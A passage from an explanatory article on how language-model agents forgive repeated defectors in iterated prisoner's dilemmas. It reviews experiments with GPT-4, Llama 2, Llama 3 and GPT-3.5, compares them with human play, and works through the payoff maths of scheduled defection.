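# Excess forgiveness of language-model agents toward repeated defectors in iterated dilemmas

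## Repeated dilemmas and how forgiveness is measured

Excess forgiveness is the tendency of some language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to keep cooperating with a partner who repeatedly betrays them. Researchers observe it in repeated games, in which players choose each round between helping each other and taking advantage. They put the rules and the record of past rounds in the model's prompt (the text it receives as input) and read its next move from its reply. A model that makes a series of moves this way is called an agent. The usual game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Some studies use the public goods game, its counterpart for groups. The clearest reports of excess forgiveness concern models from 2023 and 2024, and the evidence on newer models is mixed.

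### The dilemma and its payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. The standard payoffs come from a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1980:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

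*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) both gave language models these payoffs.

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each earns 1 point, when each could have earned 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because it earns each player an average of only 2.5 points a round.

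### What repetition changes

Playing many rounds does not by itself sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, defection is the better move there, since nothing follows it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't secure cooperation in the last, so defection is better there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* describes this as a succession of strategies, in which one that defects only in the last round displaces one that always cooperates, then is itself displaced by one that defects in the last two rounds, and so on.

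Backward induction from a known last round does not apply when the end is uncertain. Let δ be the probability that another round follows each one, and suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. In the open-ended games that Singh and colleagues ran, each round had a 5% chance of being the last, so a game lasted 20 rounds on average. Against such a partner, cooperation would earn an expected 60 points and defection 24.

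Experiments with people also vary the chance of another round. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, that chance was 7/8 in the long games and 1/8 in the short ones. Players earned 4 points for mutual cooperation, which lowers the threshold for δ to 1/4. The researchers expected participants to learn to cooperate in the long games and defect in the short ones.

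In some experiments with language models, the length of the game is known in advance. Fontana and colleagues stated in the prompt that the game would last 100 rounds, and Singh and colleagues ran both a version with a known length of 50 rounds and an open-ended one. Under strict game theory, players should defect in every round of a game with a known length, although people often cooperate anyway.

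The case for cooperating also depends on how the partner responds. A player who always cooperates gives a defector 5 points every round, so repeating the game gives the defector no reason to stop.

### Six strategies and a notation

A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history of the game. Six strategies recur in the experiments. The table shows how each would play against an opponent whose eight moves follow the script C D C C D D C C, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

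| Strategy | Rule | Its eight moves | Points | Memory-one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C C C | 15 | 1; (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D D D | 28 | 0; (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move | C C D C C D D C | 20 | 1; (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but sometimes cooperate after a defection (here one time in three) | C C D C C C D C (one possible run) | 19 | 1; (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓) |
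| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect for the rest of the game | C C D D D D D D | 25 | 1; (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3 points, otherwise switch | C C D D D C D D | 24 | 1; (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Always defect scores highest because the opponent follows a script that the player's moves cannot change. Retaliation therefore cannot make the opponent cooperate, and each act of cooperation loses the player points. Experiments with language models often use scripted or random opponents, and scores from these games should be interpreted with this in mind.

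The last column uses memory-one notation, which describes any strategy that depends only on the previous round. The number before the semicolon is the probability of cooperating in the first round. The four in brackets are the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

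The notation also covers strategies without a familiar name. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against one of several computer programs. One program had a first-move probability of 0 and the four values (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0). It defected on the first move, cooperated about 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after it had defected and the student had cooperated, and never cooperated after the student had defected.

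Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament, but it slides into mutual defection when players make mistakes, as Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they go on punishing each other in turn until one of them makes another mistake. Theorists introduced generous tit-for-tat to fix this. Some forgiveness is therefore useful, but it is hard to determine how much.

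### Counting forgiveness

Retaliation means defecting in the round after the opponent defected. Forgiveness means cooperating in that round, and the forgiveness rate, q, is the probability of doing so. In generous tit-for-tat, q is both the second and the fourth number in the brackets.

Singh and colleagues measure forgiveness as the share of an opponent's defections that the player answers with cooperation in the next round. The remaining share is retaliation.

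Fontana and colleagues use a stricter formula:

forgiveness = forgiven defections ÷ (opponent defections + penalties)

A penalty occurs when the player keeps defecting after an opponent who had defected returns to cooperating. Their measure of retaliation also differs: it divides the number of the player's reactions by the number of provocations, and counts an opponent's defection as a provocation only if it follows the player's own cooperation or occurs in the first round.

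A ten-round game shows how far the results can drift apart.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| Player | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |

The opponent defects four times. The player cooperates right after the defections in rounds 4 and 8, and retaliates for those in rounds 2 and 6. By Singh and colleagues' count, forgiveness and retaliation are both 2/4, or 0.50.

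The stricter formula also counts penalties. The opponent returns to cooperation in rounds 3 and 7, and each time the player, already defecting, defects once more. These two penalties lower the forgiveness score to 2/(4 + 2), or 0.33. The retaliation score rises to 2/2, or 1.00, because only the opponent's defections in rounds 2 and 6 count as provocations, and the player retaliated against both. The defections in rounds 4 and 8 don't count because they follow defections by the player. Depending on the formula, the same record can therefore show a player who forgives half the time, or one who forgives a third of the time and retaliates against every provocation.

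For any given game, the penalties can only lower the score. The two measures agree when the opponent never returns to cooperation, because the player then has no peace offer to refuse.

The formula doesn't specify how soon after a defection the cooperation must come. Tit-for-tat always defects in the round after an opponent's defection, so its q is zero, yet Fontana and colleagues list it among the forgiving strategies. That label makes sense only if forgiving also includes cooperating with an opponent who has gone back to cooperating. (The score of 0.33 is the same on either reading.) But this is a different disposition from tolerating a defection, which benefits a repeated defector. Resuming cooperation lets two players recover after one defects, with little risk if the opponent has really changed.

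A single rate can also combine rounds that follow a betrayal, where only the opponent defected, with rounds that follow mutual defection. Win-stay lose-shift never cooperates after a betrayal and always cooperates after mutual defection, so its pooled forgiveness rate can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how often each situation arises. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* reports on a tournament between language models in which the researchers separated the two responses by plotting each model's probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

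### How people play

Economists identify the strategies people follow mainly by inferring them from the moves or by having participants state them. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had participants state their strategies directly. Most of the strategies they stated were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, all of which are simple. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Romero and Rosokha as also finding that people favoured these three.

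*Nicer Than Humans* takes its main human baseline from a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in which the mix of strategies varied with the game. When the game was likely to end soon and betrayal paid far more than mutual cooperation, 70% to 90% of the strategies most resembled always defecting. People became more forgiving when the game was likely to last longer and betrayal was less tempting, and tit-for-tat then explained a larger share of their play.

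Taken literally, all three favourite strategies have a forgiveness rate of zero. Real players follow them less strictly, as the 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues shows. In Brussels, 92 people played with one fixed partner and 96 with a partner who changed every round. The organisers did not say how long the game would last, and the screen showed only the previous round. The payoffs were close to the standard ones, with 4 points instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator.

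Gao and Raffo (2026) report in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* that people in this experiment cooperated at an average rate of 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Those with a fixed partner earned 212 points on average, and the others earned 157. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 300 points, and constant mutual defection 100.

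Few people with a fixed partner behaved like the average. Montero-Porras and colleagues sorted them into three groups of nearly equal size, one mostly in mutual cooperation, one mostly in mutual defection, and one with mixed experiences. In the mixed group, some participants kept cooperating after their partner had defected, while others mostly copied their partner's last move. Two participants defected against each other for 50 rounds, then began cooperating in the last 25. Participants were largely still learning during the first 25 rounds, which is a reason to be cautious about shorter experiments with people or models.

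The experiment also gives a rough measure of reciprocity, the habit of making one's own cooperation depend on the other player's. When asked afterwards, 80% of participants with a fixed partner said the other player's previous move had influenced them, compared with 52% of those with changing partners.

These cooperation rates are a useful reference point, but they don't measure forgiveness, because two players who never defect reach 100% cooperation with nothing to forgive. The people in Brussels also played against other people, who could retaliate or relent, so their 56.1% is not a direct benchmark for a model that plays against a script. A fair comparison needs the same payoffs, the same kind of opponent and the same way of counting.

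### Two meanings of "excess"

Researchers have used two definitions of excess forgiveness. Under the first, a model forgives more often than people do in a comparable game. Under the second, it forgives so often that a partner earns more by defecting repeatedly than by cooperating. That threshold depends on the payoffs and the pattern of defection, not on how people play, so a model can meet either definition without meeting the other. If people rarely forgive, a model can forgive more than they do and still retaliate often enough that defecting earns less than cooperating. A model that forgives exactly as often as people do could still be worth exploiting if people forgive freely.

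## The first experiments: an unforgiving GPT-4 and a forgiving Llama 2

Two early experiments found that language models responded to defection in opposite ways. In one, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. In the other, Llama 2, which Meta released the same year, kept cooperating with opponents that defected in nearly 30% of rounds. Developers have since replaced both models many times, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

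### A partner that defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025; first version released in May 2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play two-player games against each other and against simple programs. The models were GPT-4, the older OpenAI models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters.

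In their prisoner's dilemma, a player scored 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In the prompt, the researchers gave these rules without a cover story, called the two options J and F, listed the earlier rounds and asked for a single letter. They also stated that the game would last ten rounds. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

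Three programs served as fixed opponents. One always cooperated and one always defected. The third defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, to test whether a model would start trusting it again. The table shows how often each model defected against them.

| Model | Against always cooperate | Against defect once | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
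| Claude 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 10% | 40% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against the program that defected once, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine. It earned 90 points, instead of the 72 it would have earned by always cooperating. The program earned 10 points instead of 82, so their combined score was 100 instead of 154.

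Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving and selfish, but "unforgiving" fits its record better than "selfish". GPT-4 never defected on the program that always cooperated, although doing so would have raised its score from 80 points to 100, and two copies of GPT-4 cooperated with each other in every round. Its results against all three programs exactly match those of grim trigger.

A low rate of retaliation in one match is weak evidence of how a model generally responds to its partner. The older text-davinci-003 defected only once against the program that defected once (middle column), which looks forgiving. But it defected in nine rounds out of ten against a constant cooperator and in only four out of ten against a constant defector, which is the reverse of reciprocity.

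Llama 2 never defected, even against the constant defector, and so scored nothing in that match. This could be extreme forgiveness or a habit of answering J, the label for cooperation. Llama 2 also chose J in every round of another game, where two players must agree on an option but prefer different ones, even when it played the side that earned more from F. The researchers left several smaller models out of the main experiments, including two smaller versions of Llama 2, because those models picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

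Eight of GPT-4's nine defections came after the program had already returned to cooperation. They show that GPT-4 would not resume cooperation, but not how it responds to repeated defection. The constant defector tests that, and GPT-4 retaliated against it at every opportunity.

GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive under most changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their letters and the unit of payment, added cover stories and explicit goals, and lengthened the game. Across the combinations of letters and units, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions that paid in coins.

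### Telling GPT-4 that players make mistakes

Defecting throughout is the standard game-theoretic strategy when players know which round is last, so GPT-4's refusal to forgive was not an error by that standard. But it might have failed to notice that its partner had become cooperative. To check, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points with these payoffs, the most any player could get from this opponent. GPT-4 could evidently use information about a cooperative partner, and did so to exploit the partner.

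When the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again. Retaliating once and then cooperating to the end would have earned it 74 points, compared with 90 for never forgiving, but would have raised the players' combined score from 100 to 148.

The idea came from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), in which Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A computer sometimes changed a player's move to its opposite, and participants knew how often this happened. They learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell a partner's accidental defection from a deliberate one. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another.

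In the versions where cooperation could be profitable and the computer changed one move in eight, people cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, they did so in 13% to 42% of those rounds. Many participants in the games with errors followed lenient strategies, such as waiting for two defections before punishing. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this leniency mainly to strategy rather than kindness, because punishing every accident would destroy profitable cooperation.

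GPT-4's change resembles that of the human participants, but the incentives were different. People were playing games without a known end, against partners who could respond to them, and leniency could raise their earnings. GPT-4 was playing ten rounds against a script, and forgiving lowered its score. It also behaved the same way in the last round as in earlier ones, and didn't adjust when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue, whereas people usually cooperate more when further rounds are likely. The mention of mistakes may therefore have prompted GPT-4 to be lenient without it calculating whether leniency would raise its score.

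### Predicting the partner's move first

Akata and colleagues also tried a prompting method they call social chain-of-thought. On each turn, the model first predicts the other player's move and then chooses its own in light of that prediction.

They developed the method for the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players have to agree on an option but prefer different ones. If both chose the same option, the player who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. Otherwise, neither earned anything. A fair solution is to take turns. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite and missed half the possible agreements, even though it could predict the program's choices correctly from the fifth round. With the two-step prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate from that round too.

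The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with either the ordinary prompt or the two-step version. They told participants that the other player might be a person or a machine. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched with the two-step version scored about 0.7 points more per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores hardly changed, although both players cooperated slightly more often. Participants were also more likely to think the two-step version was human.

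The structure of the games helps explain the difference. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who correctly predicts its partner's move knows which move will earn points. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a prediction matters only if the player also cares about the partner's score or about later rounds. The experiment didn't test how the two-step version would respond to a partner who kept defecting.

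### Random opponents and a test of comprehension

Fontana and colleagues set out to fix what they saw as weaknesses in earlier research, most of which had used short games and assumed that the models understood the rules. They ran 100 games of 100 rounds each in every condition. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model than GPT-4.

The opponents cooperated at random with a set probability, here called α, regardless of what the model did. An opponent with an α of 0.7 cooperates in about 70 rounds out of 100. The researchers ran games with values of α from 0, a constant defector, to 1, a constant cooperator. In the prompt, they named the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect" and told the model that a player's aim was to collect as many points as possible in the long run.

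Before the main experiment, they tested comprehension with three kinds of question:

- rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round;
- history, such as which move a player made in round 5;
- totals, such as how many points a player has so far.

They asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games. The models mostly answered between 80% and 100% of them correctly. Llama 2 had done badly on totals when an earlier prompt made it add up the history itself. The researchers then put the totals in the prompt, and its answers were almost perfect. Asking Llama 2 to reason step by step didn't improve its accuracy.

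These checks make it less likely that the models cooperated because they had misread the rules, but they don't show that a model takes the rules into account when it chooses a move. GPT-3.5 answered the questions well, yet it cooperated in roughly a fifth of rounds against an opponent that always defected.

### Why the models saw only ten rounds

The researchers also had to decide how much of the game history to show Llama 2, so they tested it against an opponent that always defects. They reasoned that once a player recognises such an opponent, the only logical response is to defect.

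With the full history in the prompt, Llama 2 was defecting consistently against a constant defector after about five to ten rounds. Then it began to cooperate more again. After round 50 it cooperated in almost every round, although the opponent had never cooperated. At the standard payoffs, a constant defector would earn 250 points in the last 50 rounds from a partner that always cooperated, compared with 50 if both players defected.

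When the prompt contained only the ten most recent rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting to the end. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the longer history exposed the model's preference for positive words such as "cooperate" and its difficulty drawing conclusions from long prompts. They used the ten-round window for all later games. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played much the same with either amount of history.

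The researchers therefore chose the window because it produced the behaviour they considered sensible. If anything, this choice reduced Llama 2's forgiveness in the main results, since the model was far more forgiving with the full history. But its forgiveness still depended on how much history it saw, which has nothing to do with the payoffs or the opponent. Later researchers have studied the effect of history length further.

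### How cooperation changed with the opponent

The three models responded very differently as the random opponents became more cooperative:

| Model | Opponent mostly defects | Opponent mostly cooperates | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Almost no cooperation while α is 0.4 or less | Cooperation rises steeply, fastest between 0.6 and 0.7 | Close to full cooperation |
| GPT-3.5 | Cooperates in 20% to 40% of rounds | Cooperation rises gradually | Still short of full cooperation |
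| Llama 3 | Cooperates in under 30% of rounds | Still under 30% | Almost full cooperation |

The researchers estimated statistically how well each of several known strategies explained a player's moves. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 most resembled grim trigger against hostile opponents and always-cooperate against friendlier ones, with the change coming when α passed about 0.6. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger throughout.

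In the best-known result, Llama 2 switched abruptly from grim trigger to something close to always cooperate as the opponent's defection rate fell below 30%, forgiving nearly every defection below that rate. GPT-3.5 changed more smoothly, over a wider range. In their abstract, Fontana and colleagues nevertheless apply the 30% figure to both models, describing them as more cooperative than people and particularly ready to forgive when the opponent defects less than 30% of the time.

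The threshold is approximate. Llama 2's cooperation rose fastest when opponents were defecting in 30% to 40% of rounds, and the best-fitting strategy also changed near the upper end of that range. The threshold comes from comparing separate games against different opponents, so it doesn't show that Llama 2 counted defections during a game and switched when they passed a limit.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when defections were rare, not when they were frequent. Some later accounts get this wrong. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that the two models cooperate until the opponent's defection rate exceeds 30%, and then forgive and do not retaliate. Llama 3 was the least cooperative of the three models against every opponent that mostly cooperated but sometimes defected, yet the paper describes it as markedly more cooperative than people.

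A player following grim trigger would produce a sudden jump like Llama 3's at the end of the scale. It stops cooperating after the opponent's first defection, and a random opponent will soon defect unless α is 1. Even when the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, its first defection comes in round 10 on average, so grim trigger cooperates in only about 10 of 100 rounds, compared with all 100 against an opponent that never defects.

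### Forgiveness that couldn't pay

Random opponents ignore the player's moves, so constant defection is the best reply to all of them. At the standard payoffs, it earns an average of 1 + 4α points a round, while constant cooperation earns 3α. Each cooperative move lowers the player's expected score by 1 + α points.

The table gives the expected scores over 100 rounds.

| Opponent's chance of cooperating | Always cooperate | Grim trigger | Always defect |
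|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 297 | 300 |
| 70% | 210 | 374 | 380 |
| 90% | 270 | 441 | 460 |
| 100% | 300 | 300 | 500 |

Llama 3, the model closest to grim trigger, thus played closest to the optimum against opponents that sometimes defected. By the same measure, Llama 2's switch to near-constant cooperation was a serious mistake. Against an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time, always cooperating scores 170 points below the possible 380. Llama 3 fell far short of the optimum only against the constant cooperator, because it cooperated there too.

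Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3's play as strategic and exploitative, and regard the other two models' cooperativeness as a sign of good values. But the prompt asked for as many points as possible, and exploitative play was the correct way to get them against these opponents. The games didn't test whether Llama 3 would also have defected against a partner whose cooperation depended on Llama 3's own, where defecting would have lowered its later score.

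### Were the models nicer than humans?

*Nicer Than Humans* did not directly test the comparison in its title. The models played against random opponents, while the human results came from published studies in which people played each other.

The main baseline came from *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), in which 266 students at New York University played many short games. After each round, the chance of another was 1/2 in some games and 3/4 in others. Games lasted about two rounds on average at 1/2 and between four and five at 3/4, and the longest lasted 23. The language models played games with a known length of 100 rounds.

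The students' behaviour also varied too much for one figure to represent a typical human. Mutual cooperation was worth 32, 40 or 48 points, while the other payoffs stayed the same. Across the six combinations of payoff and game length, overall cooperation ranged from 10% to 76%.

None of the six treatments matches the standard payoffs. One way to compare them is by the minimum chance of another round that makes cooperation worthwhile. This is 0.72 when mutual cooperation pays 32 points, 0.40 when it pays 40, and 0.50 under the standard payoffs. With a 3/4 chance of another round, Dal Bó and Fréchette found 20% cooperation at the lower payoff and 59% at the higher one. The same model could therefore look much more cooperative than people or about as cooperative, depending on which payoff is the better match.

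Fontana and colleagues' comparison between models and people also has a problem. It sets the models' play against hostile opponents beside people's play in games that discouraged cooperation through their payoffs and length, not through a partner who defected at random. A person who would defect in a short game with a large reward for defecting might still be patient with a mostly friendly partner in a long one.

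Against hostile opponents, the claimed difference is also very small. The researchers count the models as more cooperative than people because the models resembled grim trigger, while people in unfavourable games tended to always defect. Against an opponent that cooperates 30% of the time, these two strategies differ in only the first one or two of 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since it kept cooperating in at least a fifth of all rounds.

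The claim is more convincing for friendlier opponents, whose defections Llama 2 nearly always forgave. Fudenberg and colleagues provide a rough comparison, because they recorded what people did immediately after a partner's first defection. In their games without errors, people cooperated at most 42% of the time, far less than Llama 2. But a random opponent that defects in one round out of eight behaves much like a cooperative partner in their games with errors, where people cooperated up to 77% of the time. Llama 2 was still more forgiving than people in those games, but by much less.

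This check is also imperfect, because the human figures cover only first defections and the participants knew that some defections were accidents. Llama 2 had no such information and kept cooperating through dozens of defections. It was probably excessively forgiving, in the sense that it forgave more than people do, but the experiment can't show how much more.

Having people play the same games against random opponents that the models played would have given a human baseline for direct comparison. The design could have come from an older experiment, *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, in which Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play three 100-round games against a computer that copied their last move with a set probability. At the standard payoffs, constant defection is the best reply to such an opponent if the copying probability is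 below two thirds.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. GPT-4 and Llama 3 both played much like grim trigger, and Fontana and colleagues note that Llama 3's caution agrees with the earlier findings. The forgiving models were Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The later experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and neither experiment tested both that version and GPT-4, so the contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may simply be a difference between models.

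But differences between models can't explain everything, because Llama 2 took part in both experiments and behaved differently in each. Against a constant defector, it cooperated in all ten rounds for Akata and colleagues. For Fontana and colleagues, with the ten-round window, it learned to defect and kept doing so. Several features of the set-up changed at once:

| | Akata and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
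|---|---|---|
| Length of game | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
| History shown | All earlier rounds | Last 10 rounds, with totals |
| Names of the moves | J and F | Cooperate and Defect |
| Stated aim | None in the basic prompt | As many points as possible in the long run |
| Form of answer | One letter | A move and a reason |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 |

Game length alone could matter a great deal. Llama 2 needed five to ten rounds to settle into defection in the longer games, so a ten-round game might end before the change was complete. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 2 never defected in the shorter games. The letters are another likely cause, because its answers in the shorter games are consistent with always choosing J. The stated aim may also have led it to protect its score.

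Temperature probably matters less. Fontana and colleagues repeated their games with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and the overall pattern hardly changed, although GPT-3.5's gradual rise in cooperation became more abrupt at 0.1. They couldn't run this test on Llama 2 because the service they used had withdrawn it in May 2024. Llama 2's sharp threshold, the most striking sign of forgiveness in the study, was therefore observed at only one temperature.

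The experiments also used different opponents. The program that defected once tested whether a model would return to cooperation, while the random opponents tested how much defection it would tolerate. Neither experiment included an opponent that deliberately kept its rate of defection just below the level at which Llama 2 began to retaliate.

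## How scheduled defection profits from forgiveness

An opponent that knows how often its partner forgives can plan when to defect. The simplest plan is scheduled defection, in which the opponent defects in set rounds whatever the partner does. With the standard payoffs, this benefits the opponent when the partner forgives more than one defection in three. The derivation below uses those payoffs; the experimenters did not report this result.

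### The value of a single defection

Suppose an agent always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its opponent defects. The opponent defects every kth round, where k is at least 2. Each defection therefore follows a round in which the opponent cooperated, so the agent cooperates in the round of the defection. Only that round and the next can differ from mutual cooperation.

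| | Opponent's points | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Round of the defection | 5 | 0 |
| Next round, if the agent forgives (probability q) | 3 | 3 |
| Next round, if the agent retaliates (probability 1 − q) | 0 | 5 |
| Expected total for the two rounds | 5 + 3q | 5 − 2q |
| Steady cooperation for two rounds | 6 | 6 |
| Difference | 3q − 1 | −(1 + 2q) |

The opponent gains 3q − 1 points per defection, which is positive when q is above 1/3. The value of k doesn't affect this threshold, only how often the opponent gains these points. If defecting every tenth round gains points, defecting every second round gains five times as many.

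An agent that forgives with probability q loses 1 + 2q points per defection. If it always retaliates, it loses 1 point, because it scores 0 when betrayed and 5 when it retaliates, instead of 3 each time. If it always forgives, it loses 3. Forgiveness reduces the two players' combined loss from 2 points per defection to 1, but the defector receives all of the benefit and the agent ends up worse off.

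### Defecting in every round

The opponent could also defect every round. After the first round, it earns 5 points when the agent forgives, which happens with probability q, and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q a round. This is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation when q is above 0.5. Alternating defection earns (5 + 3q)/2 a round, so constant defection earns more than alternating when q is above 0.6.

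The table shows the opponent's average points per round.

| Forgiveness rate (q) | Defects every fourth round | Alternates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.90 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.50 | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.60 | 3.20 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

A self-interested opponent should therefore cooperate if q is below 1/3, alternate if it is between 1/3 and 0.6, and always defect if it is higher.

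Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study infinitely repeated games with players who react only to their opponent's last n moves. They prove that some fixed repeating sequence of moves is always a best reply to such a player, so a more sophisticated opponent could do no better. If the player remembers one move, the only sequences to check are constant cooperation, alternation and constant defection. An exploiter that knows how such an agent responds can therefore follow a fixed schedule without observing the agent's moves.

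### The limit on generosity

The limit of 1/3 matches a classic result on generous tit-for-tat. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that a player can offer unconditional generosity up to a limit without risking exploitation.

Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Molander's limit is the smaller of two fractions:

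(2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

With the standard payoffs, these fractions are 1/3 and 1/2, the same values at which alternation and constant defection become profitable. The two fractions are equal in some other games, such as the donation game, where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. In that game, both kinds of defection become profitable when q exceeds 1 − c/b.

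*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) describes a 1992 simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that produced nearly the same value. The population began with 99 random strategies and one close to tit-for-tat. All of them reacted only to the opponent's last move, and strategies with higher scores became more common. At first, the strategy closest to always defecting seemed likely to take over, but then the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread. A more generous strategy later replaced all the others. It was the one closest to always cooperating after cooperation and forgiving one defection in three.

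These results assume that the game never ends. If each round instead has a probability δ of leading to another, some defectors escape retaliation because the game ends first. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately and loses an expected 3δ(1 − q) points in the next round, so it raises the defector's expected score when q is above 1 − 2/(3δ).

| Average length of game | Forgiveness rate above which a defection pays |
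|---|---|
| No end | 0.33 |
| 100 rounds | 0.33 |
| 20 rounds | 0.30 |
| 10 rounds | 0.26 |
| 5 rounds | 0.17 |
| 3 rounds | 0 |

A forgiveness rate that is safe in a long game can be too high in a short one. If games last fewer than three rounds on average, defecting earns a higher score than cooperating, even against an agent of this kind that always retaliates.

### Staying below a threshold

Some agents may not have a constant forgiveness rate. Suppose an agent forgives every defection as long as its opponent defects in fewer than 30% of rounds, the threshold that Fontana and colleagues reported for Llama 2. An opponent that defects every fourth round stays below that threshold. Over 100 rounds, the opponent earns 5 points 25 times and 3 points 75 times, for a total of 350. The agent earns 3 points 75 times, for a total of 225. Steady cooperation would have given each of them 300.

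This example extrapolates from tests in which opponents defected at random, and Llama 2 might have responded differently to a regular pattern. Llama 2 also saw only the last ten rounds, which contain two or three defections when the opponent defects every fourth round, and three is exactly 30%. But an opponent that defects at random in 25% of rounds produces three or more defections in nearly half of all ten-round stretches, and Llama 2 still forgave such opponents almost every time. A more cautious opponent could defect every fifth round and win by 340 points to 240.

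Against an agent with a threshold, moderate defection earns more points than constant defection. If the agent switched to grim trigger at once, a constant defector would earn only 104 points in 100 rounds. An agent with a constant forgiveness rate of 1 would give the same defector 500. A model tested only against a constant defector could therefore look well protected even though a milder schedule would exploit it.

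Glynatsi and colleagues show how an agent with a longer memory can remove the incentive to defect. In the donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, an agent that counts defections over the last n rounds must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. With a ten-round memory and a benefit twice the cost, that is five percentage points per defection. The response can be mild, but it must begin with the first defection, so an agent that ignores the first two can't meet this condition.

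### Asking models for a whole strategy

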